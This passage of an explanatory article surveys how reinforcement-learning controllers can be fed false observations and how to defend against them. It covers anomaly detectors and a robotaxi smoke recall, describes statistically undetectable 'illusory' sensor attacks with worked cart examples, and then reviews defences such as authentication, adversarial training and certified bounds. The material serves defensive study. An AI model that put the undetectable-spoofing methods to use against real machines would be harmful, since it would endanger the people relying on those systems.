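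The size of the fault can also change which detector scores higher. In the pole-balancing task, PEDM outscored DEXTER 0.98 to 0.55 when random changes to the actions were severe, but DEXTER outscored PEDM 0.75 to 0.66 when the changes were minor. On the lander, PEDM's score for scaled movement rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest. An average over faults therefore depends on how severe the researchers made each one.

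### When a hand-chosen statistic is enough

Aljaafari and colleagues argue that most faults change either the overall level of a signal or its short-term shape, and that two statistics can cover both. The lander results support this for noise, dropout and shuffled readings, but not for faults that show up only in how the machine responds to its actions. The time-series detector scored 0.489 when the scaling applied only while the main engine was firing. PEDM, which takes the action into account, scored 0.636, which is better but still not good.

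*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) shows the difference more starkly, using recordings of a robot pushing an object. The recordings contained the pusher's position and the commands it received. A learned model's error in predicting the next position from the command had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.592 for a hand-chosen score based on how sharply the position changed. The test favoured the learned model, because every fault altered only the positions or only the commands. Two of the six faults altered only the commands, which a score based on positions can't detect. Taking the highest of several scores gave an AUROC of 0.957, lower than the prediction error alone, because an extra score can also make a normal run look abnormal.

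PEDM's advantage seems to come largely from using the action, which a detector can do without a neural network. Haider and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures the distance to the most similar cases in the normal data. On severe disturbances of the pole-balancing task, it scored 0.49 comparing states alone and 0.65 comparing each state together with the action and the next state. The second version matched PEDM's 0.93 on a simulated running robot, but PEDM scored much higher on pole-balancing, at 0.96. A learned model is worth training when nobody can write the prediction by hand, as an engineer can for the pole-balancing cart.

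Simple methods also do well on ordinary time series, such as server loads and medical signals. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, predict each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones and use the squared error as the score. A single calculation finds the best weights, without iterative training. This method matched or beat recent deep detectors with orders of magnitude less computation. But some learned detectors have since outperformed simple baselines. In *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), the variance of a moving window beat sophisticated deep detectors with an average rank of 4.00, where lower is better, but two large pretrained models adapted to the task ranked 3.77 and 2.13. These methods use only the signal, so they cannot take into account that the cart's readings are levelling off because it has braked.

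An engineer can start with two simple checks, a statistic over a window of recent observations and a comparison of each observation with a prediction based on the last action, and add a learned detector only if it catches faults that these miss. The detectors should be compared on the machine's own data, using faults that the agent acts on, normal runs matched by time step, and the same false alarm rate for every detector. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the detectors may rank quite differently than they do by AUROC.

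## What no check on observations can detect

All the detectors so far, hand-written or learned, look for a difference between corrupted observations and normal ones. They can miss a difference that nobody thought to look for, which a better check might find. But if corrupted observations follow exactly the same distribution as normal ones, no check that relies on those observations can beat guessing.

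### Errors that no rule anticipates

In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars on public roads because they might not detect heavy smoke. Zoox's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes an incident on 20 June in which an empty robotaxi came to a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and had no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a Zoox employee, and the emergency crew put out cones. Zoox identified no injuries.

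A rule that recognises emergency scenes by their cones would not have raised an alarm here. But Zoox's software already had some ability to detect smoke, because the filing says the new software "enhances existing capability" to do so. The filing does not give the cause of the failure, so it is unclear whether a rule was missing, a threshold was wrong or the perception software failed.

Engineers can add a rule after each incident. Zoox had strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires by 8 July, and it released the new software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. That response was fairly quick, and the incident was mild. The Tempe crash also led to better software, but it killed a pedestrian.

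A new rule may also be too narrow. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Detecting smoke would prevent only some of these cases.

How well this approach works depends on how often incidents repeat. A formula I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. Suppose a fleet of carts has 20 incidents: 12 stuck sensors, five drifting sensors and three that were each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 3/20, or 15%, so rules for the known kinds should cover most future incidents. If all 20 were of different kinds, the estimate would be 100%.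 The formula assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, which is doubtful after a software update or a move to a new city.

Every added rule also causes false alarms. A learned detector doesn't need a list of hazards and might flag smoke because it is unusual, but it will also flag harmless things that are unusual.

### False readings that look normal

Suppose the cart starts each run at a whole number of metres between 20 m and 40 m from the obstacle, with every distance equally likely. A +4 m bias present from start-up turns these distances into readings from 24 m to 44 m. A first reading above 40 m reveals the fault, but only four of the 21 starting distances produce one. In the other 17 cases, the readings are identical to those of a normal run that started 4 m further back.

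An attacker can remove even this clue by reporting 60 − d when the cart starts at distance d, then lowering the reading as a real approach would. The first reading is still equally likely to be any whole number from 20 to 40, and every later reading fits the cart's actions.

| True starting distance | First reading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 40 m | hits at 10 m/s |
| 25 m | 35 m | hits at 8.9 m/s |
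| 28 m | 32 m | hits at 4.5 m/s |
| 30 m | 30 m | stops 2 m short |
| 40 m | 20 m | stops 22 m short |

The cart crashes from nine of the 21 starting distances. The range, freshness and rate checks all pass, and so does CUSUM, because every residual is zero. If the attacker keeps sending plausible readings after the impact, the crash never appears in the sensor data.

### Why no test can do better

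A detector has to decide whether observations come from normal operation, with distribution P, or from a corrupted process, with distribution Q. However complicated it is, it divides all possible sequences of observations into those that trigger the alarm and those that don't. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under P, and the detection rate is the probability of an alarm under Q. If P and Q are the same, the two rates are equal, so a detector with a 3% false alarm rate catches 3% of attacks, the same as if it ignored the observations and raised alarms at random at the same rate.

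If P and Q differ slightly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence limits how well a detector can do:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible sequences x. For a false alarm rate α and a missed-attack rate β, every detector satisfies

α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

The left-hand side is zero only when the detection rate, 1 − β, equals the false alarm rate. A small divergence therefore keeps the two rates close.

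*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses this limit to define an attack that is hard to detect. An ε-illusory attack lowers the agent's return as far as possible while keeping the divergence between normal and attacked sequences at or below ε. In a perfect illusory attack, such as the one on the cart's starting distance, ε is zero.

The definition of an illusory attack covers whole sequences of observations and actions, so the attack can report something very far from the truth as long as the whole sequence looks normal. The SA-MDP adversary has to keep each false observation within a set distance of the truth, but successive observations need not be consistent with each other.

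### An example with one decision

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, and the reward depends on the state and the action. Without an attack, the expected return is 1.

An ordinary attacker always reports the wrong state, which lowers the expected return to 0. If a wrong action earns nothing, the published returns imply that the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

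The ordinary attack is easy to detect over many runs, because the agent observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. In Wald's sequential test, each report of A doubles the ratio in favour of an attack, and each report of B halves it. The ratio passes the upper boundary of 990 from the earlier example once there have been ten more reports of A than of B, which takes about 30 runs on average.

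The perfect illusory attacker always lies in state A but lies only half the time in state B.

| True state | Reported state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent observes A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, as it would without an attack. Its expected return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The attacker can't lower it further without becoming detectable. Two-thirds of the reports have to be B, and state A occurs only a third of the time, so at least a third of all runs must contain a truthful report of B.

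An attacker willing to take a small risk of detection could lie 60% of the time in state B. The expected return would fall from 0.167 to 0.133, the agent would observe A in 40% of runs, and the divergence would be about 0.0095 per run. Divergences from independent runs add up, so the best possible detector improves with more runs. The table shows the limit for a detector with a 3% false alarm rate over the whole period.

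| Runs observed | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 67% |

For the perfect attack, the detection rate stays at 3% however many runs the detector observes.

### Tests on four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), and moving a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged one (Hopper). For the perfect attack, they showed the agent the mirror image of the true starting state. If the pole leaned slightly left, the agent observed a pole leaning slightly right. A simulator then calculated how this imaginary pole would respond to each of the agent's actions, and the agent kept it upright while the real pole fell.

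They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding it more when the agent's return fell and less when its false observations departed from the normal dynamics. This attacker and the SA-MDP attacker could change each observation only by a limited amount, but the perfect attack had no such limit.

In an early version of the experiments, the detector was a small neural network that predicted each observation from the previous one and the last action. It flagged a run if the prediction error exceeded a threshold tuned for a 3% false alarm rate. It caught 95.6% to 99.7% of SA-MDP attacks, but only 3.5% to 4.9% of the trained illusory attacks and 3.1% to 3.6% of the perfect ones. Under the SA-MDP attack, the cart in CartPole appeared to jump sideways, which a real cart can't do.

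The table shows the average returns, where higher is better for the agent.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −1,170 | −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −179 | 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −158 | 679 |

Staying hidden barely weakened the attack in CartPole but weakened it a lot in Hopper, where the agent kept 71% of its return under the perfect attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that Hopper's foot movements depend little on what it observes.

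The detection rates for the trained attack are low partly because the detector's predictions were slightly wrong. These tasks have no randomness after the start, so an exact model of the dynamics would catch the first observation that didn't fit, however small the discrepancy. Even an exact model would not detect the perfect attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues later replaced this detector with PEDM, the ensemble of prediction networks, and added up its scores with CUSUM. The new detector also caught almost all conventional attacks and very few illusory ones. However, they had adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity on each task, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

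The researchers also showed ten graduate students short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and asked whether each clip showed the same system as an introductory video. The students marked 81% of clips with SA-MDP attacks as suspicious, but only 32% of clips with trained illusory attacks and 34% of normal clips. With ten people and a dozen clips of each kind, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between illusory attacks and normal clips.

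### What the attacker has to know and control

All these experiments took place in simulation and favoured the attacker, which knew the true state, could observe the agent's actions and had the exact function that determines the next state. To fool a physical machine for long, an attacker would need an accurate model of its motors, its load and the noise in its sensors, and would have to compute each false reading before the next one was due.

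The attacker also needs some uncertainty to exploit. If the cart always starts exactly 20 m from the obstacle and its sensor has no noise, only one sequence of readings is consistent with its actions, so any false reading is detectable. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack at all. The attack on the cart also has to begin with the first reading, because switching to a false distance mid-run would cause a jump that the rate check could catch.

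Some attacks need less knowledge. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that has only recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the agent under attack. The attacker uses them to train an imitation of the policy and a model of the safety limits, then searches for harmful errors at each step. It limits the size of each error but does not try to keep the sequence consistent, so the attack may be easier to detect. However, the same recordings might help an attacker learn what normal sequences look like.

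An attacker who interferes before training may not need a model of the environment. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attack that shuffles the names of the states. The agent learns a policy for the shuffled states, so correct observations would later lead it to the wrong actions. A detector fitted to the same training data would also learn to treat the false observations as normal.

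Replaying a recording is a simpler way to produce normal-looking data. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite incidents in which attackers fed recordings to surveillance cameras or, in the Stuxnet attack, to an industrial control panel.

### An independent sensor

These limits apply only to the observations the detector uses, so the most direct remedy is to give it information the attacker can't change. For the cart, a second distance sensor's reading would differ from the false one by |60 − 2d|. The difference is at least 2 m for every starting distance except 30 m, where the attack changes nothing. A mark on the floor at a known distance would also expose the attack.

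The second sensor doesn't have to be very accurate. In the task with states A and B, suppose the agent gets a second report that is correct 80% of the time and that the attacker can't alter. Normally the two reports agree in 80% of runs. Under the perfect illusory attack, the first report is correct a third of the time, so they agree in 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 40% of runs. Wald's test, with the same boundary of 990, would detect this in about 18 runs on average. That is soon enough to stop a slow loss of money but too late to prevent a crash on the first run.

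The extra sensor has to measure something relevant. A counter on the cart's wheels would also show the cart moving 1 m per step, but it can't measure how far away the obstacle was at the start. Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar difference in CartPole when they left part of the observation uncorrupted. An agent trained against an illusory attacker scored 182 out of 500 when it received correct information about the pole, but only 16 when it received correct information about the cart. An ordinary agent scored about 10 in both cases, so a trustworthy sensor may help little unless the policy or a separate check uses it.

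The attacker also has to be unable to alter the sensor's data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies attacks on a physical mobile robot in which the attacker can alter the camera images but not the data from other sensors, such as the lidar. If two sensors send their data through the same computer, an attacker who controls that computer can alter both.

### Authenticated channels

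Authentication protects readings on their way from the sensor to the policy. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key, and the sensor uses it to compute a short code from each reading. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for a changed reading, however plausible that reading is. The code must also cover a counter or the time of measurement, or an attacker could record valid messages and resend them later.

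Authentication requires sensors that can store a key safely, a way to replace keys and a fallback for rejected messages. An attacker who blocks or damages messages can still trigger that fallback. Authentication also doesn't verify that a reading is correct. A miscalibrated sensor attaches a valid code to a wrong distance, and so does a working sensor that an attacker dazzles with a laser. Images of a road sign that an attacker has physically changed also pass authentication.

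### Actions that test the observations

An agent can also act to test its observations. If the cart is parked and its distance reading hasn't changed for a minute, the sensor may be working or frozen. Rolling forward 1 m would show which, because only a working sensor's reading would change.

The same idea can expose a replayed recording. Suppose an attacker replays readings from a cart moving at constant speed, and the real cart brakes for 0.4 s at a random moment. The true distance should fall by 3.6 m in that time, but the recording shows a fall of 4 m. With the 0.3 m tolerance and the sensor noise from the earlier example, one test would catch the recording 86% of the time, and two independent tests would catch it about 98% of the time. Each test slows the cart by 2 m/s, and not every machine can safely brake at random.

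The test works only if the attacker can't read or predict the cart's command, or can't calculate its effect in time. A perfect illusory attacker reads the braking command, simulates the response and reports a fall of 3.6 m. If the cart carries a load of unknown weight, the attacker may not know how quickly it slows down. But the cart can use this only if it has another way to measure its deceleration, such as an accelerometer that the attacker doesn't control.

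## Training and testing policies that tolerate wrong observations

A policy can leave a safety margin for errors that no check catches. If the cart's sensor is accurate to ±4 m, the designer can make the cart brake at a reading of 16 m instead of 12 m. The obstacle is then at least 12 m away when the cart starts to brake, so the cart always stops at least 2 m short. The drawback is that it stops 6 m short when the sensor is correct, and 10 m short when the sensor reads 4 m too low.

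A neural network with a hundred inputs has no single threshold to adjust, so engineers change how they train it to make it tolerate wrong observations. They also need to test the resulting policy, and the easiest tests often fail to distinguish a tolerant policy from a fragile one.

### From random noise to a learned adversary

A test of tolerance starts with a perturbation set, the wrong observations that the agent may receive. This set often contains every observation in which each quantity is wrong by at most ε. While the agent runs, the tester replaces its true observations with ones from this set and records the return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compared several ways of choosing the replacements. They tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to control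 four simulated robots.

| Robot | No errors | Random noise | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

Random noise in its observations reduced the return of Ant, a four-legged robot, by only 7%, but a learned adversary limited to errors of the same size made the robot walk backwards.

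Random errors have a weak effect because they mostly cancel out. In Ant, the agent observes 111 quantities. Suppose an action depends equally on all of them, and each observation is off by a random amount between −ε and ε. The combined error is then typically about 6ε. An adversary that shifts every quantity by ε in the harmful direction produces a combined error of 111ε, and it can push the action the same way at every step.

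The attacks in the next two columns use gradients, which measure how a small change in each input changes a network's output. One searches for the false observation that changes the action most, which need not be the most harmful change. The other, Robust Sarsa, trains a network to estimate the finished policy's Q-values, then searches for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. Zhang and colleagues introduced both in a 2020 paper, where they also corrected a mistake in an earlier attack, which evaluated the action chosen from the false observation at that observation instead of at the true state. If a cart is 10 m from the obstacle but reads 14 m, the earlier attack uses the Q-value of holding speed at 14 m, although the cart will crash from 10 m.

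The learned adversary is a second agent that learns which errors to add to the first agent's observations. Its reward is the negative of the first agent's reward. It doesn't need the first agent's policy weights. Unlike an attack based on the policy's ordinary Q-values, it accounts for the errors it will add later.

A policy can pass a standard gradient test without being robust. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained undefended agents to reach a goal on a small map. The agents scored 4.08 on average with correct observations and 4.06 under a ten-step gradient attack, which changed their action in only 28% of the states they visited. When the researchers instead tried 32 false observations at each step and used the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state, the score fell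 to −20.75.

A learned adversary can also be a poor test of an agent. Venkatesh and colleagues trained one against a defended agent in CartPole, and in four of five runs it never made the pole fall during training. It therefore had no feedback to learn from in those runs, and the agent's perfect score against it was weak evidence that the defense worked. The researchers left that result out of their main comparison and added an adversary that was rewarded for tilting the pole.

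A learned adversary's settings matter too, so Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent on each robot, compared with 30 to 216 in the earlier work they cite. Testing one agent on one robot took about 1,382 hours of processor time. The lowest return they found is still only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a better attacker may exist.

### Images whose meaning changes

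For camera images, the perturbation set usually limits how much the brightness of each pixel can change, for example to 1/255 or 15/255 of the full range. Noise of this size can cause a network to make errors, but it doesn't remove or move any pedestrians in the image.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated car on realistic but false camera images that change what the scene means. They made the images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. One version removes the pedestrians and bicycles at a crossing, and the other makes the car appear to have passed the crossing already, so in both the car has no visible reason to brake.

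These images fall outside the small perturbation sets that most defences assume, because the pixels where a pedestrian stood can change by almost any amount. The researchers attacked five defended agents, two of which used their own diffusion models to clean up their observations. When the false images showed an imaginary sequence of events, all five scored between −21 and −20.6 in Pong, where −21 is the lowest possible score and an agent that isn't under attack scores 21. In the driving simulator they scored between 0.6 and 6.2, compared with 40.3 for an ordinary agent that wasn't under attack.

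The overall similarity between a corrupted image and the true one is a poor guide to how much the corruption harms an agent's performance. In the game Freeway, one agent with a diffusion defence scored 29.0 under noise of up to 15/255 per pixel, although the noisy images had an average similarity of only 0.75 to the true ones (identical images score 1). The agent's score fell to 21.8 on false images that altered only a few meaningful details and had a similarity of 0.999.

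Checks may catch some of these attacks. A flicker check might raise an alarm when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. The imaginary sequence is consistent with itself, but Sun and colleagues point out that a single true image would expose it. Their attacker also had access to the true state, the policy and every defence, which a real attacker might not have.

### Penalising changes of action

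One defence makes the policy less sensitive to its input. The bound on lost return in an SA-MDP shrinks if false observations hardly change the action, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for such changes:

total loss = ordinary training loss + κ × penalty

The weight κ sets how much the penalty counts. For an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, the penalty is

Σ over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

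Here a* is the agent's preferred action at the true state s, and c is a small positive constant. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the obstacle, where the agent's preferred action is braking, and the worst permitted reading is 14 m. If the network's Q-values at 14 m are −1 for holding speed and −3 for braking, the penalty is 2. Training then raises the Q-value for braking at 14 m or lowers the one for holding speed. Once the Q-value for braking is higher by at least c at every permitted reading, the penalty stops falling.

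For actions such as motor forces, the penalty is based on the squared difference between the action at s and the most different action that a false observation can cause. Ordinary gradient steps cannot find that observation if they start at the true state, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. The researchers either added random noise to the steps or used convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on how much the network's output can change over the whole perturbation set.

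The table shows their 2020 results with the first method. "Attacked" is the average return under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalty also improved these robots' return when there was no attack. In Pong, a change of 1/255 per pixel lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, while agents trained with the penalty still scored 21. But surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof, and for the Pong agent trained with a gradient-based version of the penalty, the researchers could not prove that even one action would stay the same under every permitted error.

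Later tests were less favourable. Andam and colleagues trained a new Walker2d agent with the penalty, and it scored 6,129 without an attack but only 401 against the most damaging family of attackers. This was a different agent from the one tested in 2020, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

A more basic limit is that the penalty can favour different actions at the same reading. In the cart example, with errors of up to 4 m, the penalty at a true distance of 12 m favours braking at every reading from 8 m to 16 m. At a true distance of 13 m, where the cart normally holds speed, it favours holding speed at every reading from 9 m to 17 m. No policy can do both, because the two ranges overlap from 9 m to 16 m. A heavy penalty may push the agent towards taking the same action everywhere, which would lower its return. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues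 found in 2021 that the heaviest penalty they tried lowered the return to 1,436 when there was no attack.

Andam and colleagues adjust the weight during training instead of keeping it constant. The user chooses how much return the agent may lose under attack, for example 20%. The weight rises when an estimate of the loss exceeds this limit and falls otherwise. On Walker2d, this raised the worst return from 401 to 3,866. A stricter limit did not always help. One variant scored 4,680 on HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack with a 20% limit, but only 888 with a 10% limit. Hopper remained difficult, and none of their eight methods kept a return above 1,487 there.

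### Training against an adversary

Another defence is to attack the agent's observations during training, but the obvious way of doing this works badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a Hopper agent on half its training steps, its return without any attack was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) explains how training attacks can be too strong. If an agent has to cross a narrow bridge and the adversary removes all information about its position there, more training won't help. In an open area, the same errors may do no harm. An attack of fixed strength can therefore be impossible to overcome in one place and too weak for the agent to learn anything from in another.

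Schott and colleagues address this by varying the attack's strength so that part of the return always remains achievable. Suppose the best possible return from some point is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. If the agent must be able to keep 30% of the difference, the adversary may use only attacks that leave a return of at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 achievable. They report that intermediate percentages produced policies that tolerated a wide range of error sizes and still did well without errors.

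Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead train the adversary alongside the agent. They train the adversary against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed adversary, and repeat. The agent therefore faces an adversary that adapts to its current weaknesses.

When the adversary is fixed, the agent's problem becomes partially observable, so memory can help. In an experiment on a small grid, an adversary could move the agent's reported position by one cell. The best policy without memory kept walking into a trap. A controller with eight memory states reached the goal almost every time, although it had to beat only that one adversary.

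The table shows returns under the strongest attack found. Each entry is for the agent with median robustness among 21 agents trained the same way.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Action penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Learned adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
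| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Combining memory, the adversary and the penalty gave the best returns under attack on all four robots. Memory without the adversary helped little, and returns under attack were still negative on HalfCheetah and Ant. The penalty mattered most on Ant, probably because small errors can add up across the network's 111 inputs. On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone reduced the return without an attack from 7,117 to 3,632, while the combination reduced it only to 6,157.

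### Tracking every state the agent might be in

The defences so far change the policy's training. An agent can also work out which true states remain possible and choose an action that is acceptable in all of them. The list of possible states is the belief set, M. It starts with every state, and the agent updates it in two stages. After an observation, it filters the set:

M′ = M ∩ B(observation)

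The agent narrows its set of possible states to those that a permitted error could have turned into the observation. After acting, it propagates the set by replacing each remaining state with every state that the action could lead to from there.

For example, suppose an agent moves on a grid of 16 cells, with columns A to D from left to right and rows 1 to 4 from bottom to top. Each move takes the agent one cell in the chosen direction. The agent observes either its true cell or one that shares a side with it.

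| Step | Observation | Set after filtering | Action | Set after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A1, B1, A2 | right | B1, C1, B2 |
| 2 | C1 | B1, C1 | right | C1, D1 |
| 3 | D2 | D1 | up | D2 |
| 4 | B2 | empty | | |

The agent started in B1, so its first and third observations were wrong. Even so, after the third observation the set contains only D1, the agent's actual cell.

Only D2 is left in the set, and the fourth observation, B2, is two cells away from it, so filtering empties the set. If the agent moves as assumed, this proves that at least one observation was off by more than one cell, but not which one. For example, an agent that went from A1 through B1 and C1 to C2 would fit every observation except the third.

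The belief set therefore also serves as a plausibility check. It never raises a false alarm while its assumptions hold, because a correct update never removes the true state. An empty set can also mean that the movement model is wrong, as it would be on the oily floor.

The alarm may come late. Suppose the cart assumes errors of at most 4 m, and its sensor freezes just after a correct reading of 30 m. Five steps later the true distance is 25 m, so the error is 5 m, which breaks the limit. The set then runs from 26 m to 29 m. It excludes the true distance but raises no alarm because it isn't empty. It becomes empty only on the ninth step. With an assumed limit of 0.5 m, it would be empty on the second step, but then ordinary noise must never exceed 0.5 m. A statistically undetectable attack, such as the one on the cart's starting distance, never empties the set.

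To choose an action, the agent finds each action's lowest Q-value over the set and takes the action for which this is highest:

action = argmax over a of [min over m in M′ of Q(m, a)]

Suppose the cart reads 14 m and its set runs from 10 m to 18 m. The penalty is the square of the impact speed, plus 0.5 for each metre the cart stops short. Once the cart starts braking, it keeps braking until it stops.

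| True distance | Hold speed for one step | Brake now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −10 | 0 |
| 14 m | −1 | −2 |
| 18 m | −1 | −4 |
| Worst case | −10 | −4 |

An ordinary agent would use the row for 14 m and hold its speed, while an agent following the worst-case rule would brake. If earlier readings had narrowed the possible distances to between 13 m and 18 m, the penalty for holding speed would be at most 1, and the worst-case agent would hold its speed too.

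### Worst-case training or worst-case choice

In the original version of this method, which Sun and Zheng published in 2024, the agent chooses actions by the worst-case rule above and also learns its Q-values from worst-case estimates of the next state. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two. They trained all their agents under attack, some with worst-case estimates and others with ordinary ones, and then tested each set of Q-values with both rules for choosing actions.

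Their main test used a grid of 25 cells, with observations off by at most one cell. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for reaching the gold, and −10 for hitting a bomb. An episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent reaches neither. The researchers repeated the training with 500 random seeds and tested each agent with no attacker and against each of 21 learned attackers. The table shows average returns. Its last column uses the lowest of the 22 results for each seed.

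| Training | Rule at test time | No attacker | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary estimates, under attack | ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary estimates, under attack | worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Worst-case estimates, under attack | ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Worst-case estimates, under attack | worst-case | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from the rule used at test time. Switching from the ordinary rule to the worst-case rule improved the lowest return on 89.6% of seeds for agents trained with worst-case estimates, and on 76.4% for agents trained with ordinary estimates. When both groups used the worst-case rule, the agents trained with worst-case estimates did better on 65.4% of seeds. Training under attack helped very little when agents were trained with ordinary estimates and tested with the ordinary rule.

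The attackers' knowledge also made a large difference. The full worst-case method averaged −159 against attackers that could not see the belief set and −435 against those that could.

On this grid, the full worst-case method scored −687 without an attacker, while an ordinary agent scored 7. The belief set still contained 3.6 cells on average, and an agent that avoids every risk in all of them may never reach the gold. About 70% of the method's episodes without an attacker ran to the 1,000-step limit. On 268 of the 500 seeds, its return was lower with no attacker than with any of the 21 attackers. The researchers suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map, but they haven't tested a larger one.

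The method looks much better on the other two tasks. On a continuous version of the map, with errors of up to half a step in each direction, the full method scored 3.67 without an attacker, compared with 4.08 for ordinary agents. The search that cut the ordinary agents' score to −20.75 cut the full method's to 1.98. Memory was essential, since a version that considered every state within the error limit of the latest observation but ignored earlier ones scored −26.02.

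In CartPole, ordinary agents and agents trained with the full method both scored the maximum 500 when their observations had no errors. The table shows averages over five seeds with errors of up to 0.05 in each quantity.

| Test | Ordinary agent | Full worst-case method |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 291 | 484 |
| Search over 32 false observations | 300 | 459 |
| Learned adversary rewarded for tilting the pole | 300 | 420 |

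Venkatesh and colleagues also applied the worst-case rule to the ordinary agents' Q-values without more training. These agents scored 500 in the first two tests, which is strong evidence that the rule provides the protection. But it works only for small errors. In a smaller test with two seeds and errors only in the pole's sensors, the lowest average return fell from 500 at an error limit of 0.05 to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

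Each decision in CartPole took 1.14 milliseconds with the worst-case rule, 34 times as long as usual, but that would hardly matter at ten decisions a second. The need for an accurate model of movement is a bigger obstacle, since these belief sets used the simulator's exact dynamics. An engineer who has such a model could add the rule to an existing agent, but should first test the agent on error-free observations. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, using the rule only when the belief set is large or the best two actions have similar Q-values.

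### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proven minimum return that holds for every observation error within a stated limit, so it doesn't depend on finding the strongest attacker. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (September 2026) computes certificates for Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, in which the agent decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out.

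The method deliberately adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. A small error then only slightly changes the probability of each noisy observation. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the total error is at most ε, the probability of any event changes by at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If returns run from 0 to 1, the average return can't fall by more than this amount.

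For Lunar Lander, σ is 0.05. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical policy with an average return of 0.9.

| Total error | Largest possible fall | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 |

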